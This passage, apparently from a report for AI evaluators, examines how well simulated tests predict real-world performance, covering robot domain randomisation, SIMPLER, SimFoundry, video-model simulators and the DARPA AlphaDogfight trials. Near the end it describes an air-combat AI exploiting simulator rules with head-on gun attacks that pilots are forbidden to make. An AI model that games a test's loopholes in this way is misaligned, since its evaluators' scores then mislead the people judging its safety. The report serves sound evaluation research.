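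On 480 real webcam pictures, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. That was three to five times its error on simulated pictures (0.3 to 0.5 centimetres), but accurate enough for a robot arm to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy depended on variety in the training pictures. It fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures, and when Tobin and colleagues left the irrelevant objects out of training, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

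The realistic scans in Gervet's navigation study had produced end-to-end policies that failed in most of their real searches, so low visual fidelity in training is a poor reason to expect low ability in the real world. (Finding a known shape on a table is also a much easier problem than finding a toilet in a strange house.)

A later OpenAI experiment trained vision networks to estimate which way a Rubik's Cube was facing, with and without randomised images. The network trained without them was off by 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees in reality, which made it useless. The one trained with them was off by 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality, so choosing the network with the better simulated score would have meant choosing the one that failed in reality.

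Peng and colleagues applied the idea to physics by training a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 properties, including the puck's mass (from half to twice its real 200 grams) and its friction (over a fiftyfold range). They calibrated the simulator very little. The policy succeeded in 91% of simulated trials and 89% of 28 real ones. It did just as well with a packet of chips stuck to the bottom of the puck.

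A simpler policy, with no memory of previous steps, succeeded in 67% of 12 real trials when trained with randomisation and in none of 10 when trained without it. Peng and colleagues also found that randomising the time between actions mattered far more than randomising the robot's link masses. Holding the masses fixed in training reduced the full policy's real success rate to 64%, while holding the time between actions fixed reduced it to 29%.

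### OpenAI's block-turning hand

Turning a block in the palm of a five-fingered hand was a much harder test. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained OpenAI's policy entirely in simulation. They scaled masses by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and friction by factors from 0.7 to 1.3. They also added effects that the physics engine lacked, such as delays, slack in the motors and small random shoves to the block. Each trial's score was the number of target orientations the hand reached in a row before it dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

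To see what the randomisation contributed, the researchers trained five policies with different parts of it removed and ran each ten times on the real hand. They interleaved the policies' trials in case the hand changed during the day.

| Training simulation | Median rotations on the real hand | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisation | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physics | 2 | 3.5 |
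| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomisation | 0 | 1.1 |

Each policy had only ten trials, and the fully randomised policy's results ranged from 1 to 50, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be chance, though the difference between 13 and 0 is not. Randomisation also increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100.

Randomisation narrowed the reality gap but did not close it. The same policy reached a median of 50 in simulation, the maximum the test allowed, but 13 on the real hand. The gap remained even though the test simulations were themselves randomised, and so might have been expected to be a fair sample of possible conditions.

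A year later, after engineers had altered the robot's fingertips, a wrist pulley and other parts, OpenAI ran the same policy on it again. The mean real-world score fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0. A real-world trial is better evidence than a simulated one, but its result still applies only to one machine at one time.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Andrychowicz and colleagues had set their ranges by hand, with a lot of trial and error on the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI replaced this with automatic domain randomisation in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training starts in a single simulation based on measurements of the hand. The program then repeatedly picks one property, sets it to the edge of its current range, draws the rest at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. The range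 grows by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold and shrinks if it is below a lower one. The simulations therefore get harder only as the policy improves.

The researchers first tried this on the block. They tested each policy in simulations with the old, manually set ranges, and then ten times on the real hand.

| How the training ranges were set | Mean rotations in simulation | Mean rotations on the real hand |
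|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, narrowest | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, wide | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, wider | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatically, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two policies with the widest ranges also trained for longer and on more computers, so width alone does not explain their scores. The fair comparison is between the hand-set policy and the "wide" one, because they trained for the same time with the same settings. The hand-set policy did slightly better in simulation but about five times worse on the real hand.

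The hand-set policy had an advantage in the simulated test because it had trained on exactly the ranges used there. The simulated scores correctly ranked the other five policies, which lacked this advantage. This suggests that simulated scores are more informative when a system has not trained in the simulations used to test it, although even then the scores were far too high.

Ordinary software worked out the moves for solving the cube, and the hand only had to carry them out. Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten attempts at one standard scramble. Their best policy, trained over several months, completed at least half of the sequence (15 quarter-turns of a face) in 60% of attempts. It completed the full sequence of 26 quarter-turns, as many as the hardest possible scramble needs, in 20%. That is two successes in ten, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. A policy trained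 with manually set randomisation ranges did not reach the halfway point in any attempt.

Those figures also depended on a cube whose internal sensors measured the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the same policy got halfway in 20% of attempts and never finished. The hand did achieve the headline result, but only in a cage with motion-tracking equipment and with the modified cube.

### When the theory promises success

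Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which the method has to succeed. They treat the simulator as a set of *M* possible worlds and assume that the real one is among them, though nobody knows which. They then ask how much reward the trained policy gives up by not knowing:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_r^* - J_r(\pi)$$

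where $J_r(\pi)$ is what the policy earns in the real world and $J_r^*$ is the most that any policy could earn there. This differs from the reality gap, which compares one policy's scores in two settings. A policy could be the best possible in the real world and still score far lower there than in simulation, because the real world happens to be one of the harder ones. So the theory bears on whether a policy will work, and not on whether its simulated score is accurate.

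Suppose some policy gives up at most *C* in each of the *M* worlds. Randomised training finds the policy with the lowest average loss, so that average is also at most *C*, and the total across all the worlds is at most *M* times *C*. Because no loss can be negative, the loss in the real world cannot exceed that total.

What remains is to find a policy with a small *C*, and this is where memory comes in. Such a policy can spend its first steps finding out which world it is in and then do whatever is best there. In the block example, a hand with memory could start at 2.10 newtons, notice that the block is light and relax its grip. A policy without memory has to use the same force forever. For a task of *H* steps, Chen and colleagues prove that

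$$\text{Gap}(\pi^*) = O\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

where *D* limits how many steps it takes, on average, to get from any situation to any other. The loss grows roughly with the square root of the task's length, while the reward on offer grows with the length itself, so the loss per step shrinks as the task goes on. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows even more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of *H*.

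OpenAI's experiments fit this account. On the real hand in 2018, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 rotations, while two versions without memory reached 3.5 and 3. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the contents of the policy's memory could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. In the 2019 simulations, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and wiping the memory partway through a trial slowed the policy down again, so a very short test would understate what such a system can do.

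However, the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for an actual robot. With 1,000 possible worlds, *M* cubed is a billion, and even ignoring every other factor, the bound is uninformative until the task has lasted a billion steps. OpenAI's hand made about 12 decisions a second, so a billion steps would take more than two and a half years.

The assumptions matter more than the size of the bound. The theorem requires that training finds the best possible policy and that the robot can always recover from a mistake. Chen and colleagues show that without recovery, the loss can be as large as the whole reward. A hand cannot recover from dropping its block, which was the most common failure in 2018. When properties vary continuously, training must also have a reasonable chance of drawing a world close to the real one. The bound is divided by that chance, so wider ranges make it worse.

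*Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises later theory, which covers narrower questions, such as how efficiently the method uses data when the system is linear.

### Where the method breaks

The assumption that the real world lies inside the ranges fails most obviously when the simulator has no setting for an effect. OpenAI's block sometimes caught on a screw hole in the robot hand, but the simulated hand had none. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a ball, they never got more than a few rotations in a row. They suspected that they had not varied any rolling behaviour, or that a ball is more sensitive to details like the screw holes. Widening the ranges for mass and friction could not have fixed either problem.

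Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, put this in general terms. Changing a simulator's mass or friction has the same effect as adding extra turning force at the robot's joints. These changes can produce only certain patterns of force, so if the difference between the simulated and real robot follows another pattern, no settings will reproduce it. Real gears and motors create such differences because their friction changes with speed and position in ways that simple motor models leave out.

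Their remedy is to add forces that depend on what the robot is doing, generated by a small neural network that gets new random weights in each episode. A full-sized humanoid trained this way coped better with unfamiliar conditions than one trained with ordinary randomisation, both in simulation and in reality. The method covers many more possible errors, but only those that act like a force at a joint, which excludes problems such as a fogged camera.

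Randomisation ranges can also be set around the wrong values. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes walking robots that trained with too much friction, came to rely on grip that the real floor did not provide, and fell.

If every range is very wide, the policy becomes overly cautious. Suppose the engineer in the block example allows for blocks of up to 450 grams. The best fixed force is then 3.39 newtons, about three and a half times what the most likely block needs, and the reward on that block falls to 0.66. The hand still drops the heaviest block when it is slippery, because squeezing hard enough to hold it would lower the reward too much in the other cases. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) reports that overly broad ranges also lead to risk-averse behaviour and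 slower learning in practice.

OpenAI's widest ranges gave the best transfer, which seems to contradict this. But its program widened a range only while the policy was still doing well there, and the policy had a memory that let it adapt. When Akkaya and colleagues instead trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, wider ranges made learning slower. Very wide ranges can work if the policy can tell the simulated worlds apart and trains for months.

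Even if a policy does well in every simulation in the set, those results can't show whether the set covers real-world conditions. The same question applies to software, where *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trains tool-using AI agents with random typing errors, failed connections and irrelevant tools.

### How far the method reaches now

Engineers now tend to measure what they can and randomise the rest. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) says that careful measurement has replaced heavy randomisation, whereas *FADA* (2026) calls randomisation standard for humanoids. Both can be right, because a typical system randomises moderately around measured values. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends this approach and warns that too much variation reduces precision in tasks that need speed and accuracy.

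Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), in *VIRAL*, used this combination to train a humanoid, the Unitree G1, to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another, using its own camera. For the fingers, they replayed a real grasping motion in the simulator and adjusted the simulated joints until the simulated motion matched the real one. They then randomised the lighting, materials, camera position, image quality and delays. With no training in the real world, the robot succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials. A person with more than 1,000 hours of practice controlling the same robot remotely succeeded every time but was slightly slower, and a person with about an hour's practice succeeded 73% of the time. As with Spot, existing software handled balance and walking.

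Training in simulation can now rival training on real examples. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 simulated demonstrations completed 43.3% of its real-world tasks, against 46.7% for one trained on 100 real demonstrations. When the researchers changed the objects, the table or the robot's starting place, a version trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 69% of the time, against 23% for the one trained on real demonstrations. The second comparison is unequal because the simulation-trained robot had more demonstrations, but extra simulated demonstrations cost far less than real ones, which is much of the reason to use a simulator.

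The most useful things to randomise have also changed. Tobin and colleagues needed a thousand textures and gained only a little from moving the camera. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that for current robot models that take in images and written instructions, varying the camera position and table height helped much more than varying backgrounds and lighting.

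Robot hands have improved more slowly than robot legs. In 2022, *DeXtreme* used automatic randomisation to train a cheaper, camera-guided hand with four fingers to turn a block, and its best run reached 112 rotations in a row. But *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes turning objects within the hand as "challenging and not fully addressed", and attributes this to poor touch sensors and poor models of the motors. Newer systems keep the 2019 method and add to it. *ADEPT* (2026) automatically widens the range of object masses, up to three times the normal value, as its policy improves. *Ego2Real* (2026), which trains two hands to work together, first measures the hardware and then randomises the remaining errors in the joints and delays. It also starts training in weak gravity and raises it to normal strength as the hands learn.

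## Simulations built to predict real robot performance

Most of the simulators in the last two sections were for training robots. Roboticists also build simulators solely to test robots trained elsewhere, usually on recordings of people operating real robots by remote control. AI evaluators are in much the same position, since they test finished systems that have usually had no practice in the test environment.

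The demand for these simulations comes from general-purpose robot policies, which use camera images to try to carry out written instructions. Testing a policy properly requires many combinations of object, room and wording, and someone has to reset the table after each real trial.

### How SIMPLER copies a robot's surroundings

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments in which a Google robot works at a table or cabinet and a smaller arm, the WidowX, works at a table or sink. They wanted the simulation to be only as realistic as needed for the better of two policies in simulation to also be the better one in reality.

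Li and colleagues first tuned the simulated arm's controls so that a policy's command to move the gripper two centimetres to the left would have the same effect as on the real arm. They replayed commands from existing recordings of the real arms and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the recorded path, in both position and angle. A search program then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to reduce that error. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm had missed a Coke can that the real arm picked up, but with the fitted settings it picked up the can too.

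To make the simulated images, the researchers photographed the real scene, erased the robot and the movable objects, and used the rest as a backdrop for the simulated robot and objects. They also copied colours and textures from photographs onto the simulated objects and arm. The method takes little work, but it needs a fixed camera and does not reproduce shadows accurately.

Li and colleagues were much less careful about the objects' physics. They gave most objects a uniform density, which they looked up online or got from GPT-4, and a friction value typical of the material.

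### Measuring a wrong ranking

Li and colleagues report the same correlation between simulated and real scores that Kadian and colleagues used, but they added a second measure because correlation can mislead. Suppose policy *i* scores $r_i$ in reality and $s_i$ in simulation. For each pair of policies, the rank violation is

$$V_{ij} = |r_i - r_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[(s_i < s_j) \neq (r_i < r_j)\right]$$

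The bracketed term equals 1 if the simulation puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 if it does not. A wrongly ordered pair therefore costs as much as the two policies differ in reality. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the worst violation for each of the *N* policies and averages them:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} V_{ij}$$

Zero is the best possible value. Here are three invented policies and three invented simulators:

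| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| Policy B | 70% | 35% | 75% | 20% |
| Policy C | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Correlation with real success | | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

Simulator 1 has a perfect correlation although it halves every score. Simulator 2 has a correlation of 0.95 but ranks B above A, even though A is 20 points better in reality. A and B therefore each have a violation of 0.20 and C has none, for an average of 0.13. Simulator 3 ranks the policies correctly despite having the lowest correlation of the three. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates.

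MMRV does not detect Simulator 1's fault either. That hardly matters to an engineer choosing between policies, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a system succeeds more than half the time would wrongly clear both A and B.

### SIMPLER's results

Li and colleagues ran more than 1,500 paired trials across eight kinds of task. The first four rows below are for the Google robot and the last four for the WidowX.

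| Task | Policies | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Coke can | 6 | 0.976 | 0.031 |
| Move one object near another | 6 | 0.855 | 0.111 |
| Open or close a drawer | 6 | 0.915 | 0.055 |
| Open a drawer and put an apple in it | 6 | 0.969 | 0 |
| Put a spoon on a towel | 3 | 0.827 | 0 |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 3 | 0.575 | 0.111 |
| Stack one block on another | 3 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 3 | 0.990 | 0 |

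These are good results for such a rough copy, but the perfect correlation for stacking blocks means very little. Two of the three policies never succeeded in either setting, and the third succeeded in 3 of 24 real trials (12.5%) and 4.2% of simulated ones. Any simulator in which only that policy succeeded would have had a correlation of 1.000.

The simulation's errors on the task of moving one object near another matter more for judging danger. The whole MMRV of 0.111 comes from one pair of policies. Octo-Base succeeded in 35% of real trials but only 4.2% of simulated ones, while a barely trained version of a policy called RT-1 succeeded in 1.7% of real trials and 5% of simulated ones. An evaluator who saw only the simulated results would have concluded that neither policy could do the task.

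Octo-Base's simulated scores were misleading partly because of the colour of the simulated arm. Its success rate in simulation was 0% with the arm's original colours and 29.3% with one of the corrected versions. Even so, the simulation had suggested that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy, RT-1-X, and Li and colleagues confirmed this by wrapping the real arm in gift paper.

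The team also checked which kinds of realism the predictions depended on. In the Coke can task, worse joint settings raised the MMRV from 0.031 to as much as 0.100. Changing the can's mass and the gripper's friction shifted success rates by up to 15% but left the ranking mostly intact. In the drawer tasks, correcting only the colours of the drawer and the arm widened the average gap between real and simulated success from 27 to 33 points. Adding the photographic backdrop to these corrections reduced the gap to 14 points. Li and colleagues suspect that a scene whose parts don't match disrupts a policy more than one that is uniformly artificial.

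They also tried averaging over many scenes with varied lighting, backgrounds and table textures, which is domain randomisation applied to testing. This gave an average correlation of 0.778 on the Google robot's tasks, compared with 0.924 using the photographic backdrop. Variety helps in training, but in a test it mostly adds scenes that don't look like the place where the robot will work.

SIMPLER covers only rigid objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extended the approach to soft objects and found correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real performance.

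### SimFoundry and the harder tasks

Building SIMPLER's scenes took a lot of manual work. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automated most of it. The system uses existing AI models to pick out each object in one video of a table, generate its 3D shape, place it in the scene and estimate its mass and friction. This takes about five minutes per object. For the robot tests, a person then spent a few minutes adjusting each scene.

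The study compared five policy architectures on seven tasks, with 25 trials per policy on each task. The mean correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.911, and the mean MMRV was 0.018. But the study tested only three of the architectures on the three hardest tasks, and a correlation based on three points is weak evidence. Even if simulated and real scores were unrelated, three policies would produce a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in seven.

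The averages also hide a large difference between easy and hard tasks. These are the results for one policy, π0.5, which had extra training on 50 real demonstrations for each of the last three tasks:

| Task | Real success | Simulated success | Correlation across all policies tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a cup | 92% | 88% | 0.995 |
| Put a cup in a bowl | 100% | 92% | 0.907 |
| Put two fruits on a plate | 72% | 80% | 0.960 |
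| Clear a table into a box | 40% | 36% | 0.810 |
| Stack a bowl and cup on a plate | 100% | 64% | 0.883 |
| Put a marker away in a drawer | 60% | 20% | 0.915 |
| Throw a cup in a lidded bin | 48% | 4% | 0.910 |

The correlation is about the same for the bin and the bowl, but the simulated score for the bin is one twelfth of the real one. Ranawaka and colleagues say that small errors in the copied scene can lead a policy into unfamiliar situations, especially in long tasks. When they started the marker task with the drawer already open, π0.5's simulated success rose from 20% to 76%, so opening the drawer had caused most of the failures. In a long task, the simulated score can fall below the real one because one badly copied step is enough to end the attempt.

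Ranawaka and colleagues also tested the same policies in a rival simulator, PolaRiS, where the mean correlation was more than 0.59 lower. For the cup and bowl it was negative. *PolaRiS* (2025) had reported much stronger correlations than earlier simulators achieved, but its method includes a little extra training on simulated data before the test, which Ranawaka and colleagues left out. They also built the PolaRiS scenes themselves, and people rarely get the best possible results from a competitor's tool. The two results are compatible if how well a simulator predicts real performance depends on the whole testing procedure as well as the software.

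### A video model as the simulator

SIMPLER and SimFoundry both calculate forces and contacts. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the physics engine with Veo 2, Google's video-generation model. Google DeepMind trained the model further on robot recordings to generate what the robot's four cameras would show next, given an image of a scene and a series of robot movements. The policy responds to the generated images with new movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks success or failure.

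The team compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The model ranked the versions well but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

The video model's main advantage is that testing a new scene requires only an edited image. The researchers added coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to images, ran the policies in the resulting videos and then set up the same scenes for real. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce performance the most and extra toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real performance across the four kinds of change was 0.86. Policies were harder to compare on unfamiliar objects because all of them did badly.

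They also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour, which is risky to provoke on a real robot. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The team reproduced these scenarios with props, and the real robot did the same things.

Those real trials make the findings convincing, but a search that found no unsafe behavior would be much weaker evidence of safety. Choromanski and colleagues report that the model simulates contact poorly, particularly with small objects, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere. Injuries and breakages usually involve contact, so the model is least reliable for the events that matter most in a safety test. Eight seconds is also too short for many accidents to develop.

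### Scores that are too high or too low

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested policies on the SO-101 robot arm and found that every policy did better in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones, largely because the real bin was much lighter and easier to knock away. The benchmark's developers recommend treating simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones.

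That advice would be dangerous as a general rule. Simulated scores were far too low on SimFoundry's hardest tasks and too low in the video model. *DREAM* (2026) found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 and no ranking errors, yet simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. Replacing physics with a learned model does not determine the direction of the error either. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a learned simulator whose scores were slightly too high on three of four tasks.

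A simulation's error can also differ between two policies doing the same task, as it did for Gervet and colleagues' robots. In one of nine comparisons in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), one policy had a success rate of 40% in reality and 37.5% in simulation, while the other had 35% in reality and 73.75% in simulation.

### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

It is possible to measure the error for the policy in question. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. An evaluator runs *n* trials both in reality and in simulation, matching the object and starting position, and then runs *N* more in simulation only. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the estimate of real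 success is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

where *f* is a simulated result and *y* a real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first term is the average of the extra simulated trials. The second is the average amount by which reality beat the simulation in the matched trials.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 34 of 50 real trials (68%) and 30 of the 50 matching simulated ones (60%). The simulated success rate is 8 points too low. In 1,000 further simulated trials the robot succeeds 64% of the time, so the corrected estimate is 64 + 8 = 72%. This is higher than the 68% from the real trials alone because the 50 matched situations seem to have been slightly harder than usual, given the robot's lower success rate on them in simulation.

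The precision of the estimate depends on how often the matched trials agree. Here are two ways of getting those same totals:

| Result of the 50 matched trials | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 29 | 25 |
| Only the real trial succeeds | 5 | 9 |
| Only the simulated trial succeeds | 1 | 5 |
| Both fail | 15 | 11 |
| Corrected estimate, with approximate 95% margin | 72% ± 10 points | 72% ± 15 points |

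The 50 real trials alone would give an estimate of 68%, plus or minus 13 points. Adding Simulation A makes the estimate about as precise as 87 real trials would. Simulation B has the same overall success rate, but adding it makes the estimate less precise than the real trials alone. More simulated trials would barely help in either case, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 matched pairs. In *SO-101 Bench*, matched trials agreed between 56% and 91% of the time, a range that includes the agreement rates in both examples.

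Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used stricter margins of error that hold for any number of trials. With 60 matched pairs of simulated and real trials, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for one policy and over 20% for another. The correlations between simulated and real results were 0.72 and 0.59, respectively.

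The guarantee applies only if the matched trials are a random sample of the situations the evaluator cares about. Even this experiment met that condition only roughly, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate library of 3D models. If running the real trial would mean committing a crime or starting an epidemic, evaluators have no matched trials and cannot use the method.

### New tasks and new policies

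A simulator that predicts real performance well under some conditions may not do so under others, even closely related ones. Badithela and colleagues' correlation of 0.59 came from trials with four starting positions for the object. When they kept the same robot, policy and simulator but dropped one position, which was hard in both simulation and reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulated trials stopped being useful. The simulation distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict the smaller differences among the rest.

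A simulator's predictions can be much less accurate for a new policy. *Sim-as-eval* (2026), a set of working notes on this research, describes a test by the developers of AutoEval, a system that runs real robot trials with little human help. They tested a newer policy, Open-π0, on a sink task, using both the real WidowX robot and a SIMPLER-style simulation of it. The policy failed all 50 simulated trials but succeeded in 47 of 50 real ones. Nobody could have predicted this mismatch from the simulator's record with earlier policies.

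*A Practical Recipe* compared three simulators against one set of real results. The rank correlation, which measures how closely the simulated ordering of the policies matched the real one, was 0.70 for the best simulator and 0.40 for the worst. An evaluator with only one of these simulators would have needed real trials to find out how well it ranked the policies.

A few matched real-world trials of the new policy would have exposed the Open-π0 error. A policy that succeeds 94% of the time on the real robot has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing three trials in a row. Robot engineers can therefore check a suspicious simulated success rate of zero in an afternoon, as long as they don't accept it because the simulator's predictions were correct for earlier policies.

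## Air combat and drone racing from simulator to flight

Roboticists can test software on a real robot arm in an afternoon, but letting untested software fly a fighter jet could kill someone. At first, the only evidence of the software's ability in air combat therefore came from simulation, which makes this case closer to the problem that AI evaluators face. The US military has since flown the technology, so evaluators can check how well the early simulated wins predicted performance in flight. Drone racing requires some of the same skills but uses machines cheap enough to crash, and its researchers have published much fuller results.

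### Five simulated dogfights

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. Eight teams had spent less than a year building AI systems to fly simulated F-16 fighters in close-range combat. The winning system, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew the simulator in a virtual-reality headset. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the AI won 5–0.

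Banger was a strong opponent who had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours and had recently qualified as a weapons instructor. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, he survived longer in each fight but never hit the AI's aircraft. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) report in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the AI won by shooting with great accuracy as the two jets flew towards each other, and that most of the fights ended at that point.

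Five fights are a small sample. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's win rate would run from about 48% to 100%. But Heron's win was not a fluke. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that the runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0.

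### What the simulator gave away

The simulator used an open-source model of the F-16's flight physics that engineers generally consider accurate, and the AI had to work the same basic controls as a pilot. The simulation was easier than real air combat mostly because of how the task was structured.

The simulator gave the AI the opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor error. DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory built the simulator, list this perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features. They also tried to give Banger, the human pilot, the same information through the headset, so the AI did not have a secret advantage. But Banger had to read a display, while the AI received exact numbers and could adjust its controls 50 times a second.

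The gun was also unrealistic. Pope and colleagues explain that an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000$$

and zero at any other distance. There were no bullets, so the gun could not run out of ammunition or miss a target inside the cone. The formula also rewarded getting close, since the gun did twice as much damage per second at 1,000 feet as at 2,000.

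That made head-on attacks attractive. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour cross the whole gun zone in about 1.4 seconds and, if they keep going, collide less than 0.3 seconds later. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, but Pope and colleagues do not list collision as a way to lose.

Air Force training rules forbid such attacks. Pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The rules are partly meant to prevent accidents, but the Center for Public Integrity adds that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. Banger followed the training rules at first, but the AI did not have to. Habitat's simulated robots similarly took a shortcut by sliding along walls, because the simulator had removed the consequences of doing so.

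The AI's freedom from the rules should still carry some weight in judging danger. The rules protect pilots in training, but an air force that sent uncrewed aircraft into a war might accept collisions that no pilot would risk. Flying debris would still be a hazard, but some behaviour that looked like cheating in a contest could be useful to an attacker.

### Flying a real F-16

DARPA had planned to test the AI on small drones before moving to full-sized aircraft. It skipped the drones because the Air Force had the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, AI systems from four teams flew it against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but no major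 problems.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The safety pilots could switch the AI off at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

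Accounts differ on whether the 21 flights include the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023, which suggests that they do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 before the dogfights began.

The software changes came to almost 5,000 lines per flight, so the move to a real aircraft took a lot of engineering. That figure does not measure how wrong the simulator was, because it does not separate corrections to the AI's flying from other work, such as safety features. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme by then, told reporters that the simulations had lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team added these basic rules before the live flights.

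Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes another correction in *Autonomy for the World*. Before live flight, its AI was supposed to score a kill in more than 90% of offensive fights and be shot down in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. But in early flights, the pilots found that it closed in too aggressively when attempting a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb tying its closing speed to its distance from the target, which engineers built into its training. The company says that precision and safety improved immediately. Because it has a product to sell, it has reason to overstate the improvement, but little reason to invent the original fault.

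One would expect this fault in a system trained with a gun like the one in AlphaDogfight. The live tests also required aircraft to stay at least 1,000 feet apart, which ruled out the part of AlphaDogfight's gun zone where damage was greatest.

### The missing score

Officials withheld the win-loss ratio from the live dogfights for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Hefron also argued that asking who won missed the purpose of the tests, which was to show that a team could test such an AI safely. That is a reasonable defence of the programme, but anyone judging how dangerous the AI is needs to know the results.

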